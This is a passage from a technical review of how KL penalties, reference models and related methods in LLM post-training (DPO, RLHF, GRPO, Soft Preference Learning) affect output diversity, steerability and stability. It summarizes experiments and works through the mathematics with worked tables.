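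| Task | Share of the drop that is real narrowing |
|---|---|
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 83% |
| Mathematics | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | under 10% |

The low shares may be misleading for programs, because two programs can have similar embeddings and still work differently. A second measure compares the structure of the code. On this measure, Think's correct programs scored 0.53 for HumanEval, and the base model's scored 0.89 for MBPP. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that Think's programs had become more alike in structure, but the two scores come from different sets of problems.

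When a model's answers are less varied, sampling several and taking the most common one also helps less. On GSM8K, this voting added 24 points to the base model's accuracy but only 0.4 to Think's. Think had little room to improve, so it is fairer to compare models with equal accuracy. On a set of algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and a version of Think with its reasoning switched off both solved about 49%. The RL-Zero model's correct solutions were twice as diverse, and it gained 15 points from voting, compared with 7 for the Think version. But voting counts only final answers, so the gain depends on how much the wrong answers differ from each other. Models with more varied correct solutions may gain more only because their wrong answers also vary more.

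Turning off Think's reasoning did not restore its diversity, though it sharply reduced accuracy on hard tasks. The researchers infer that the loss of diversity comes from the trained weights, not from reasoning before it answers.

### A penalty toward a model that is already narrow

At the start of reinforcement learning, Think had 34% of the base model's diversity and Instruct had 39%. A very strong penalty toward these starting models would have kept each model near its starting figure. So on average, a penalty could have preserved at most about 5 points of Instruct's diversity. For Think, it would have opposed the 4-point recovery that occurred during reinforcement learning.

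A larger β cannot add diversity that the reference model lacks, and the Olmo 3 measurements indicate how much diversity a reference model can lack in practice. These measurements also help explain why sweeps of β may find small effects on diversity even when the penalty works as intended. A developer who wants more variety could instead broaden the fine-tuning data or choose a reference model with more diverse outputs.

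A KL penalty could matter more on some tasks than it does on average across the 15. On GSM8K, Instruct's reinforcement learning stage alone removed 37% of the base model's diversity. A penalty toward the model from the previous stage might have prevented much of that loss, perhaps while lowering accuracy.

Karouzos and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning without a KL penalty can partly reverse the narrowing from DPO, because the model can recover answers that earlier stages suppressed. This remains a hypothesis because they had no version of Olmo 3 trained with a penalty for comparison, and the same penalty-free method reduced diversity in the Instruct line. The Think and Instruct lines also differ in data and starting points, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of either.

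### One-sided data under three training methods

If the data causes the loss, different training methods should produce it from similar data. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLHF separately instead of in sequence, so their experiment cannot show which stage of a normal pipeline produces the loss. It can test whether a single method causes it.

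The researchers used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposing cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. The training always favored one side. All three methods made that side increasingly dominant when the prompt specified no perspective. They also made models worse at answering from the opposing side when a prompt asked for it, which the researchers call a loss of steerability. Both effects extended to topics left out of the training.

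When the model failed to answer from a requested perspective, it usually also failed to recognize which answer expressed that perspective. Further fine-tuning on recognition alone restored much of the lost steerability without greatly changing the model's default answers. Narrow default answers and a lost ability to express other perspectives are therefore partly separate problems, and repeated sampling from a neutral prompt detects only the narrow defaults.

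Dierking and colleagues also varied the penalty and found that, in both DPO and RLHF, a weaker penalty led to a greater loss of steerability after the same number of training steps. (Their β is larger when the penalty is weaker, because they multiply the KL by 1/β.) This agrees with the mathematics but is the opposite of what Kirk and colleagues found for diversity. The design made this result more likely because the starting models could follow either perspective, so the penalty pulled the trained models toward that broader behavior. It also helped that there were only two possible answers, so the researchers could calculate the expected reward and the KL exactly in RLHF, which removed the noise from estimating them with sampled text.

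Stopping early might have protected steerability just as well, because the researchers' own checkpoints show that it also fell as training went on.

### Recipes without a reference penalty

Several developers have stopped penalizing drift from a reference model. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the model family above, describes this as common practice. It says that removing the penalty lets the model change more freely and did not cause overoptimization or unstable training. *GLM-5* (2026), on an open model built for coding and longer tasks, reports removing the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement". Saving compute is another motive, since the training code must otherwise run the reference model on every sampled answer. *GUI-Libra* (2026) notes that many projects with verifiable rewards drop the penalty for efficiency.

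*Kimi K3* (2026) introduces an open model from Moonshot AI with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Lambert, the company used neither a KL penalty nor a reference model.

*Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative case. It gives a recipe for training terminal agents, models that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer, and sets β to zero. Lambert, a coauthor, explains in his lecture that a small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered reward. He seems to use "collapse" to mean a training run breaking down, not a loss of diversity. He gives no figures, so the size of the tradeoff is unknown.

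The team found other ways to prevent these breakdowns, which often came after about 300 steps. They computed the model's last layer at higher numerical precision, sampled 32 attempts at each task instead of 8, and made the simulated computers more reliable. Fixing the simulated computers alone could allow a run that would have collapsed at 300 steps to continue smoothly for 1,000. The penalty may therefore have been compensating for faults the team could fix directly.

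The agent still generalized when trained without a KL penalty. The 9-billion-parameter version was trained only on terminal tasks, but its score on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, rose from 72% to 93%. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software, rose from 46% to 55%. Ivison and colleagues do not report these scores for a version trained with the penalty.

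These recipes are weak evidence about how the KL penalty affects diversity. Developers justify their choices by speed, reward and stability, and rarely publish measurements of diversity with and without the penalty. They also tend to choose settings by benchmark scores, which mostly measure whether a model's first attempt is correct, so a recipe that narrowed a model's answers could look like an improvement.

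### Limits on drift from the sampling model

Developers who drop the reference penalty still limit how far the model moves from the copy that generated its training answers. Large projects use one program to generate text quickly and another to train the model, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even when the weights are identical. Asynchronous training makes this difference larger.

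*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) treats these as separate problems. It uses PPO's clipping to limit the change that comes from updating the weights, and a method called IcePop to handle the disagreement between the two programs. IcePop ignores any token for which the ratio of the two programs' probabilities falls outside a set range. *Every Step Evolves* (2025) tested IcePop with a range of 0.5 to 5. Standard GRPO without a KL term became unstable as the disagreement grew, while IcePop limited the disagreement and stabilized training.

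Ivison and colleagues used a different test, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), which uses the difference between the two probabilities instead of their ratio. They set the limit at 0.1. The table applies both rules to two tokens.

| Probability when sampled | Probability in training | Ratio | Difference | IcePop | DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 10 | 0.0009 | ignores the token | keeps it |
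| 90% | 75% | 0.83 | 0.15 | keeps it | ignores the token |

A rare token can have an extreme ratio even though the model's behavior has hardly changed, while a common token can have a modest ratio even though its probability has shifted a lot. Lambert describes the ratio as a noisy, single-sample estimate of the divergence that DPPO tries to measure directly.

He argues that such limits matter more now because agents work through long tasks. Over twenty or more rounds of commands and results, small mismatches add up and derail training before drift from the starting model does. In the terminal-agent runs, training became less stable beyond 10 rounds and was stable below 5.

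Other experiments confirm that keeping a model close to the one that generated its training samples can prevent breakdowns. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained models without any reference penalty. A basic policy-gradient method collapsed, but adding clipping prevented this, even without GRPO's correction for outdated samples. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.04, measured from the sampling model. Without the penalty, GRPO's error grew during training when rewards were sparse. Those models learned from scratch, so they had no earlier abilities for a reference model to preserve.

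These methods limit each update or discard unreliable parts of it, but they do not pull the model back toward its starting point. The fact that they stabilize training is therefore no reason to expect them to preserve diversity or old abilities.

### The quality of the reward

Some developers still use a KL term. *HunyuanOCR-1.5* (2026), on a model that reads text in images, combines one with IcePop. *GUI-Libra* trains agents that operate apps and websites, and rewards an action for matching a recorded demonstration. Matching actions are reliably good, but a different action might be equally valid and still earn nothing. The paper argues that in this setting a KL penalty keeps the agent close enough to the reference model for its scores on recorded data to predict how well it will work in live use.

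An automatic reward can also be wrong. When Ivison and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, inspect their original 14,601 terminal tasks, it flagged 76% as having checks too weak to confirm that the agent had finished the job. The team repaired most of the tasks and dropped the rest, instead of using a penalty to limit the damage from a bad reward. The agent scored 66% on a small terminal benchmark after training on the revised tasks, compared with 60% after training on the originals.

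That option is harder with a reward model trained on human preferences, because there is no explicit check to inspect and rewrite. *Olmo 3* claims that removing the penalty did not cause overoptimization in training with verifiable rewards. This offers little assurance about RLHF, where Gao and colleagues did find overoptimization.

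## Experiments that change the reference model

A penalty toward a narrow supervised model cannot restore lost variety at any β, but changing the reference model might. Researchers have tried stronger fixed references, references that change during training, references with reweighted probabilities, and mixing the reference back in after training. Many of these changes also loosen or tighten the constraint on the model, so their results are best compared with those from changing β alone.

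### A stronger fixed reference

The InstructGPT researchers used the pretrained GPT-3 as the reference and still did not fully recover the lost benchmark scores. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, instead tried references stronger than the model being trained. They applied DPO to two supervised 7-billion-parameter models, one derived from Mistral 7B and the other, Tulu 2, from Llama 2. The reference was either Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, Llama-3-70B-Instruct or the supervised model itself. The table gives each pairing's best length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers with GPT-4's own.

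| Model in training | Before DPO | Itself as reference | Mistral-Instruct as reference | Llama-3-70B as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 7.57 | 16.25 (β = 0.01) | 20.25 (β = 1) | 15.37 (β = 0.01) |
| Tulu 2 | 8.50 | 10.46 (β = 0.02) | 7.85 (β = 1) | 11.17 (β = 1) |

A better reference model raised the Mistral model's score more than lowering β did. When the model served as its own reference, its score rose from 14.03 at β = 0.1 to 16.25 at β = 0.01, then fell to 12.36 at β = 0.005. No β in that sweep came close to the 20.25 it scored with the better reference.

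But Mistral-Instruct itself scores 20.55, so the trained model only caught up with its reference, and a developer who already has such a reference could use it instead. At β = 10, a pair of answers adds almost nothing to the loss once the model favors the chosen answer by half a nat more than the reference does. The Mistral model still scored 18.74, so most of the gain may have come from learning the reference's preferences.

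The best β was also much larger with a suitable stronger reference, and the DPO loss may explain this. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) explains that a reference that ranks a pair wrongly weakens the gradient that would correct the ranking. Suppose the reference favors the rejected answer by 20 nats, and the model starts as a copy of it. The pair's weight in the gradient starts at 0.5. When the model gives both answers equal probability, the weight has fallen to 0.12 at β = 0.1, but only to 0.45 at β = 0.01. A small β therefore helps the model correct wrong rankings inherited from the reference, which is less necessary when the reference is better.

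The supervised Mistral model gave the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one in only 43.5% of held-out pairs. After DPO with itself as the reference, this rose to 49.5% at β = 0.1, 60.5% at β = 0.01 and 70.4% at β = 0.005. The model trained at β = 0.005 had the lowest AlpacaEval score in the sweep, so ranking more pairs correctly did not guarantee better responses.

A stronger reference can also make results worse. With Mistral-Instruct as the reference, Tulu 2 ended below its original score, and its output degenerated at β = 0.1 and below. Liu, Liu and Cohan suggest that the reference must resemble the model in training, for example by sharing a base model, but four pairings are too few to establish this. In *sDPO* (2024), a 7-billion-parameter reference that had already had preference training gave better results than a stronger one with 70 billion parameters. *sDPO* attributes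 this to the earlier preference training, but similarity between the models could also explain it.

Removing the reference worked less well. Liu, Liu and Cohan trained the Mistral model with only an entropy bonus, which is equivalent to using a reference that gives every text the same probability. Its best score was 12.84. Its answers averaged 745 tokens, compared with 359 tokens for the best model that used itself as the reference.

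The main experiments measured answer quality, rankings and length, but not diversity, calibration or forgetting. The target keeps the reference's relative probabilities of equally good answers, so a more varied reference should allow more varied output even at a small β. A reference that has already gone through preference training could make output less varied, even if it raises the win rate.

### What a reset does to the total constraint

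ProRL, a 2025 recipe for long reinforcement learning runs, periodically resets the reference by replacing it with a recent copy of the trained model. To see the effect on the optimum, suppose training reaches its target before each reset. The first round ends at

π₁(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β )

This model becomes the reference for the second round, which ends at

π₂(y) ∝ π₁(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( 2r(y)/β )

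Each further round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, so after k rounds

π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( r(y) / (β/k) )

This is the target for a single run at β/k with the original reference. The table applies the result to the earlier example, in which 80% of raters prefer one of two answers and the original reference gives each 50%. Every round uses β = 1.

| Rounds | Probability of the majority answer | KL from the latest reference (nats) | KL from the original reference (nats) | Equivalent single β |
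|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1 |
| 2 | 94.1% | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 98.5% | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 99.9999% | under 0.00001 | 0.69 | 0.1 |

The KL from the latest reference shrinks while the model keeps moving away from the original reference. Resets therefore limit each step but loosen the constraint on total drift. Reporting only β = 1 and the KL from the latest reference would make a nearly deterministic model look tightly constrained.

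In practice, a run with resets can differ from a run at β/k. Smaller steps may keep training stable where a small β would make it break down. But resets can make accidental losses of diversity permanent. Suppose two answers are equally good, the original reference gives each 50%, and chance has moved the model to 90% and 10%. A penalty toward the original reference would pull the model back toward an even split, but after a reset the penalty holds it at 90% and 10%. Resets could therefore reduce diversity more than the formula predicts.

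Training can limit each update without loosening the total constraint. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) uses two KL terms, one toward the supervised model with coefficient λ and one toward the model from the previous update. (The "reset" in the title refers to the texts from which the model continues writing, not to the reference model.) When training converges, the model and its previous version are the same, so the second term is zero and the final distribution depends on λ, as with an ordinary KL penalty.

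### A running average as the reference

Instead of resetting the reference at intervals, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, move it a little at every training step:

θ_ref ← (1 − μ) · θ_ref + μ · θ

θ stands for the trained model's weights, θ_ref for the reference's weights, and μ is usually 0.01. If the trained model stopped changing, the reference would close half the distance to it in about 69 steps.

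The reset formula has a continuous version. If the model always kept up with its target, and averaging weights had the same effect as averaging log-probabilities, then after t steps the model would match the optimum for a fixed reference with a penalty coefficient of β/(1 + μt). With β = 0.1 and μ = 0.01, this coefficient falls to about 0.001 after 9,000 steps. In real training the model lags behind its target, so the constraint still loosens, but more slowly.

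Ramé and colleagues compared a moving reference with a fixed one by training Google's open Gemma 7B model on conversation prompts. With the fixed reference, learned reward leveled off at about −0.62 for β = 0.1 and about −0.46 for β = 0.01. With no penalty, reward rose quickly, but the KL reached 200 nats after about 1,000 steps. With the moving reference and β = 0.1, reward kept rising, and the trade-off between reward and KL was better.

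A smaller fixed β might give as large a gain. At low KL, the run with β = 0.01 matched the moving reference. It fell behind only after its reward leveled off, when a smaller β would have let the reward keep rising. Ramé and colleagues discuss fixed values of 0, 0.01 and 0.1, but none near 0.001. In theory, the optimal policies for a fixed reference already lie on the reward–KL frontier, so a moving reference can do better at equal KL only if its training gets closer to that frontier.

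A higher learned reward at the same KL also may not mean better answers, as Gao and colleagues found with the ordinary penalty. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that their reward model is accurate only at low KL, so they compared answers side by side, on a scale where a positive score favors the model being tested. The model trained with a moving reference scored 0.16 against Mistral 7B v2 and 0.07 against Mixtral. Google's released Gemma 7B 1.1 scored 0.16 and 0.08, so the moving reference alone brought no clear improvement over that model. The main results do not compare diversity or calibration under fixed and moving references.

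*EMA Policy Gradient* uses a running-average reference model in training on verifiable rewards. Its 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 53.9% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. The method also changes the KL estimator, so the score does not isolate the effect of changing the reference.

### Updated references in DPO

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2024) updates the reference model during training in DPO and two related methods, IPO and KTO. The soft update blends the trained model's weights into the reference at every step, and the hard update replaces the reference with a copy of the trained model at fixed intervals.

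Updating the reference model during training was meant to reduce overoptimization, which occurs in DPO even without a separate reward model. DPO often lowers the probability of both answers in a pair, and the lost probability goes to texts outside the training data. As the loss flattens, the gradient shrinks and this shift becomes hard to reverse. A hard update makes the model and the reference identical again, which restores each pair's weight in the gradient to 0.5. In a small simulated task, both hard and soft updates reduced the shift toward texts outside the data.

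IPO gives the simplest example of how updating the reference model relates to β. It trains the model to raise the log-odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by 1/(2β) relative to the reference, which is 5 nats at β = 0.1. If the model reaches that target and then becomes the new reference, the target moves another 5 nats away. After four such rounds the total increase is 20 nats, the same as the target for one run at β = 0.025.

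With the soft update, DPO worked best when the reference moved 50% to 60% of the way toward the current model at every step. Such a reference is almost a copy of the model, so the loss hardly weakens during training. How much the model changes in total then depends mostly on the learning rate and the number of steps.

Updating the reference raised win rates for all three methods tested. For Pythia 6.9B on Reddit summaries, the gains were 8.4% for DPO, 14.3% for IPO and 15% for KTO. For Llama 3 8B on general instructions, they were 9.5, 15.1 and 2.3 points. Some of the improvement could come from the looser constraint, since Liu, Liu and Cohan also improved DPO by lowering β.

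A comparison at equal KL is better evidence that updating the reference model does more than lowering β would. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B and measured its KL from the original supervised model. GPT-4 rated the answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as coherence, helpfulness and harmlessness. At the same KL, models trained with updated references received higher ratings than those trained with a fixed reference. If changing β only moves a model along a single curve of quality against KL, a smaller β could not produce this difference. However, the test covers one small model and one narrow set of prompts, and the main results concern quality and KL, not diversity or calibration.

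### A reference reshaped by a guide function

A moving reference follows the trained model, including any loss of variety. Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, instead multiply the original reference's probabilities by a guide function, q, that favors answers the model might otherwise neglect. The target becomes

π(y) ∝ q(y) · π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β )

In the earlier example of a familiar and an unusual proof, the ordinary target keeps the reference's ratio of 15 to 1. Setting q to 5 for the unusual proof and 1 for the familiar one would reduce the ratio to 3 to 1 at every β. The product q · π_ref need not sum to 1, since a constant factor does not change which model is best.

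The new penalty also splits into two parts:

KL( π ‖ q · π_ref ) = KL( π ‖ π_ref ) − E[ log q(y) ]

Multiplied by β, this is the ordinary penalty plus a bonus of β · log q(y) for each answer, so reshaping the reference is equivalent to changing the reward.

The difficulty is choosing q without knowing which rare answers are correct. Lee and colleagues tested three versions. One multiplies token probabilities by random factors near 1, and another favors rare tokens. The third, called Branch, favors answers that pass through points where the model is unsure how to continue. At each token, its factor is

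q_t = 1 + γ · max( H_t − τ, 0 )

H_t is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, τ is a threshold and γ sets the strength. The factor for a whole answer is the product of the factors for its tokens, so ten uncertain points with a factor of 1.2 each would raise the answer's weight about sixfold. Branch therefore favors answers with more uncertain points, which may include answers that are just longer. It does not directly favor the rarer option at any point, because the factor there is the same for every possible next token.

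Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with GRPO and tested on AIME, AMC23 and the hardest problems in MATH-500. The table gives averages over these three sets of math problems.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.7% | 70.8% |
| GRPO with the ordinary penalty | 26.6% | 71.4% |
| GRPO without a penalty | 25.8% | 70.1% |
| GRPO with forward KL | 26.5% | 72.7% |
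| SAGE, random factors | 26.7% | 72.2% |
| SAGE, rare tokens | 25.2% | 71.8% |
| SAGE, Branch | 28.4% | 72.9% |

Branch had the highest average on both measures. Removing the penalty raised the reward during training but lowered both test scores, so a looser constraint probably doesn't explain Branch's gain. A sweep over nonzero values of β would test this more thoroughly.

The gains are small compared with the noise. About two-thirds of the improvement in pass@1 over ordinary GRPO comes from AMC23, which has only 40 problems. Accuracy there rose from 43.0% to 46.5%, with standard deviations of about 6 points across five seeds. Random factors alone produced about half of the gain in pass@256, so it is unclear how much the entropy signal contributes.

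Lee and colleagues also added Branch to two other algorithms, BNPO and DAPO. Average pass@256 rose from 69.9% to 71.5% with BNPO and from 69.6% to 71.2% with DAPO. The versions without Branch had no KL penalty, so these comparisons combine the effect of the guide function with the effect of adding a penalty. On a model already trained for long reasoning, Branch improved on GRPO by only 0.3 points in both pass@1 and pass@64.

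A keyword search provides some evidence on diversity beyond pass@256. It found proof by contradiction in 3.3% of correct AIME solutions after training with Branch, compared with 0.8% after ordinary GRPO. In a test of generalization, Branch also did better on logic puzzles unlike the training problems. The main experiments do not measure calibration or the loss of earlier abilities.

### Averaging weights after training

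A developer can also bring the reference back after training has finished. The cheapest way is to average the two models' weights:

θ_mix = (1 − η) · θ_start + η · θ_trained

The mixture is the starting model at η = 0 and the trained model at η = 1. It runs at the same speed as either model, and a developer can try many values of η without further training.

Ramé and colleagues first combined two models they had trained separately from the same starting model. The two changes in weights were nearly at right angles, so an ordinary average of them would have been about 71% as long as either change. They used a spherical average, which preserves the length, and the combined model had a higher reward than either model alone. They then averaged the combined model with the starting model.

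As η fell, KL dropped proportionally more than reward. This is expected for small changes, because reward grows roughly in proportion to the change, while KL grows roughly with its square. The mixtures also had higher reward than the models saved during training at the same KL. Longer training helped even at low KL, provided that η was smaller.

Repeating the whole procedure improved the model further. After the third repetition, it scored 0.26 against Mistral 7B v2 and 0.18 against Mixtral. Later repetitions brought no gain. The first three repetitions took 46,000 training steps across six runs, about five times as many as one ordinary run.

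This model scored higher than Gemma 7B 1.1 on the mathematics test GSM8K (66.8% vs. 55.6%) and the general-knowledge test MMLU (57.6% vs. 56.4%). These comparisons do not measure forgetting, because Gemma 7B 1.1 is a separately trained release and not the model's starting point. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* gives more direct evidence about forgetting. It found that averaging weights preserved old abilities with less loss of reward than raising β did.

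### Mixing probabilities to imitate another β

Averaging weights has no exact relation to β, but combining the two models' output probabilities does. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, use the relation behind DPO, in which the trained model's probability for an answer, divided by the reference's, reveals the reward up to a constant. Raising that ratio to a power λ gives the target for a different penalty:

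π_{β/λ}(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · [ π_β(y) / π_ref(y) ]^λ

In the 80/20 example, a model trained at β = 1 gives the majority answer 80%. Setting λ to 2 raises this to 94.1%, the exact target at β = 0.5, and setting λ to 0.5 lowers it to 66.7%, the target at β = 2. A λ between 0 and 1 mixes the reference model back in, while a λ above 1 extrapolates beyond the trained model, much as further rounds of training with resets would.

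In practice, the software works one token at a time and combines the two models' scores for each next token, known as logits:

mixed logits = λ · (trained model's logits) + (1 − λ) · (reference's logits)

This is exact only for a one-token answer, as with a change of temperature. The formula also assumes that the trained model reached its target. If it did not, the mixture carries over part of the error.

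The approximation worked well when Liu, Guo and colleagues compared it with retraining. They trained a summarizer on Reddit posts at β = 0.1, then used λ from 0.5 to 10 to approximate β from 0.2 down to 0.01, and also trained new models at those β values. On 1,000 posts, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge, the mixtures and the retrained models had similar win rates. Both sets of results indicated that β = 0.1 was too strong for this task, so the researchers could have used the mixtures to guide their choice of β without a full sweep.

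Extrapolating too far made the output worse. In a task that rewarded only summaries of a certain length, a larger λ raised the reward but lowered the quality of the summaries. In another task, a model had to rewrite a list of arguments without adding anything. At λ = 0.011, close to the reference, it invented content. At λ = 2 it invented less, and at λ = 5 it copied the arguments word for word and produced some incoherent text.

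Running two models doubles the time and memory needed for each answer. Liu, Guo and colleagues found that averaging the two models' weights instead avoided this increase but performed worse. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) trains a single model to reproduce the mixture's probabilities, which moves the extra computation from use to training.

The main mixing experiments measured reward, win rates and examples of lost fluency or accuracy. They did not measure diversity, calibration or scores on unrelated benchmarks, though the formula gives clear predictions for diversity and calibration. In the earlier calibration example, mixing with λ = 0.1 would lower the confidence of the model trained at β = 0.1 from 99% to 78%, the same drop that retraining at β = 1 would produce. Diversity must return to the reference model's level as λ approaches zero, because at λ = 0 the mixture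 is the reference model.

In the sweep by Kirk and colleagues, a stronger penalty reduced diversity. Mixing their β = 0.05 model with its reference at λ = 0.05 would approximate β = 1 without new training, which gives a way to check this result. If the mixture were much more diverse than the model they trained at β = 1, the loss of diversity would have come from the training run rather than the objective.

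## Experiments that change the form of the penalty

When only the reference model changes, one coefficient still controls both how evenly the model spreads its probability and how closely it follows the reference. Researchers have also tried splitting the penalty in two, replacing it with another divergence, and adjusting the reward so that rare good answers stay in the target distribution. Some of these changes could add diversity just by keeping the model closer to its starting point, which a larger β might also do. The fairest test of each change is whether it gives more diversity than the original penalty with a tuned β at the same quality.

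### Separate weights for entropy and cross-entropy

Soft Preference Learning, the method of Slocum and colleagues, gives entropy and cross-entropy their own coefficients, α and β, and its optimum is proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp( r(y)/α ). They train it with a variant of the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ( α · log[ π(y_w|x) / π(y_l|x) ] − β · log[ π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] )

When α = β, this is the ordinary DPO loss. A larger α makes the model respond less sharply to the same difference in reward. GX-Chen and colleagues add an entropy bonus with coefficient η to an ordinary KL penalty and derive the same optimum as Soft Preference Learning with α = β + η.

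Two coefficients can produce distributions that no single β can. Suppose the reference model writes a familiar correct proof 15% of the time, an unusual correct proof 1% and a wrong proof 84%. Correct proofs receive a reward of 1 and the wrong proof receives 0.

| α | β | Familiar proof | Unusual proof | Wrong proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 93.7% | 6.2% | 0.02% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 90.5% | 6.0% | 3.4% |
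| 0.2 | 0.1 | 78.5% | 20.3% | 1.3% |

Doubling both coefficients, which is the same as doubling β in the ordinary penalty, makes errors more common and leaves the familiar proof 15 times as likely as the unusual one. Doubling only α reduces that ratio to about 4, with fewer errors than doubling both.

The advantage depends on how the errors are distributed. If the reference spread its 84% evenly over 84 different wrong proofs, the last row would have an error rate of 10%, while the other rows would not change. A larger α favors all rare answers, and usually many more of them are bad than good.

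### Temperature on whole answers

The optimum of Soft Preference Learning is the DPO target raised to the power β/α and renormalized:

[ π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) ]^(β/α) = π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp( r(y)/α )

The ratio α/β therefore acts as a temperature on the probability of the whole answer. The usual temperature on each token can give a very different result. Suppose an answer begins with A or B with equal probability. After A, one continuation has a probability of 50% and 50 others have 1% each. After B, two continuations have probabilities of 40% and 60%.

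| Answer | Original | Temperature 2 on tokens | Temperature 2 on whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, main continuation | 25% | 6% | 10% |
| A, all 50 rare continuations | 25% | 44% | 70% |
| B, first continuation | 20% | 22% | 9% |
| B, second continuation | 30% | 28% | 11% |

The main continuation of A starts out more likely than the first continuation of B. Applying a temperature to tokens reverses this order, while applying it to whole answers preserves it. Slocum and colleagues consider preserving the order an important advantage, because the answers that most people prefer remain the most likely.

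But the whole-answer temperature also gives the 50 rare continuations a larger total share than the token temperature does. If they were nonsense, the model would write more nonsense, so the formula can't fully explain why Soft Preference Learning produces more readable text in practice. The training data may be part of the reason. The loss compares only the answers in the data set, which are ordinary text, so it never directly rewards a garbled one.

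### Diversity and quality in chat answers

Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons of chat replies. They kept β at 0.1 and varied α/β from 1 to 11. For the baseline, they sampled a DPO model at token temperatures from 1 to 1.5, and at higher temperatures with three common methods for excluding unlikely tokens.

They measured quality by win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark, the score of a separate reward model, and likelihood under the reference model. They measured diversity by embedding distance and by GPT-4o mini's ratings of logical disagreement and of variety in content. Soft Preference Learning had a better trade-off than DPO with token temperature on all nine pairs of quality and diversity measures. On six of the nine, it also had a better trade-off than the methods that exclude unlikely tokens.

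The paper's example prompt asks for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close family member. Both DPO stories in the paper are about a "Dr. Amelia" and her father. At a token temperature of 1.4, one DPO story breaks down into fragments of code and foreign characters. At α/β = 2, Soft Preference Learning produces two mostly readable stories about doctors with different names and relatives, though the family relationships in the second are confused.

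Quality still fell as α grew, though the output never became mostly nonsense, even at the highest settings. Slocum and colleagues found the best settings between ordinary DPO and α = 1, the value at which the model would reproduce the raters' split if the reference had no preference. They suggest that a large α may also preserve raters' random errors. At α/β = 2, with β = 0.1, an 80/20 preference still becomes odds of about 1,000 to 1, so a moderate setting gives the minority preference far less than its 20% share.

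These comparisons don't include DPO with a larger β. At β = 0.2, DPO would respond to differences in reward exactly as Soft Preference Learning does at α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, so any remaining difference between their results would come from Soft Preference Learning's weaker pull toward the reference. The experiment therefore shows that Soft Preference Learning improves on changing the temperature after training, but not that separating the two terms improves on tuning β.

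### Repeated attempts at mathematics problems

In the mathematics experiment, Slocum and colleagues took a Mistral-7B model fine-tuned on chat data and trained it on UltraFeedback with DPO or Soft Preference Learning. They then sampled 128 solutions to each of 200 problems from GSM8K and 200 from the harder MATH set. The table shows the share of problems with at least one correct solution.

| Problems and attempts | DPO | DPO, token temperature 1.1 | Soft, α/β = 1.1 | Soft, α/β = 1.2 |
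|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K hard, 1 attempt | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| GSM8K hard, 128 attempts | 48.8% | 54.1% | 58.3% | 43.1% |
| MATH hard, 1 attempt | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| MATH hard, 128 attempts | 28.0% | 30.6% | 29.2% | 31.9% |
| GSM8K medium, 128 attempts | 85.3% | 80.2% | 81.1% | 74.4% |
| MATH medium, 128 attempts | 69.1% | 62.7% | 62.0% | 67.0% |

Soft Preference Learning did best on the hard problems with many attempts, while ordinary DPO did best on the medium ones. On easy problems, DPO was far ahead at a single attempt. On GSM8K, for example, it solved 34% of them, compared with 24% for Soft Preference Learning at α/β = 1.1.

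One reason for the gain on hard problems is that 30% to 40% of DPO's solutions were duplicates, according to conference slides by Slocum and colleagues. Another is that, over many attempts, a small gain on a hard problem can outweigh a larger loss on an easy one. If a problem has a chance p of success on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose a higher temperature raises p from 1% to 2% on a hard problem and lowers it from 50% to 40% on an easy one. The average success rate on a single attempt falls from 25.5% to 21%. With 128 attempts, the chance of solving the hard problem rises from 72% to 92%, and the chance of solving the easy one stays near 100%.

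The size of Soft Preference Learning's advantage is uncertain. The best setting of α/β was 1.2 on the hard MATH problems but 1.1 on the hard GSM8K problems, where 1.2 would have done worse than ordinary DPO. The lead over DPO sampled at a token temperature of 1.1 is about 4 points on GSM8K, which is at most nine problems, and about 1 point on MATH. When Slocum and colleagues added min-p sampling, which drops tokens far less likely than the most likely one, DPO did better on the hard GSM8K problems and Soft Preference Learning did better on the hard MATH problems.

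The experiment followed a published recipe that used β = 0.01, but raising β to 0.1 substantially improved problem solving. The paper does not report trials of larger values, so the best β for many attempts could be higher still.

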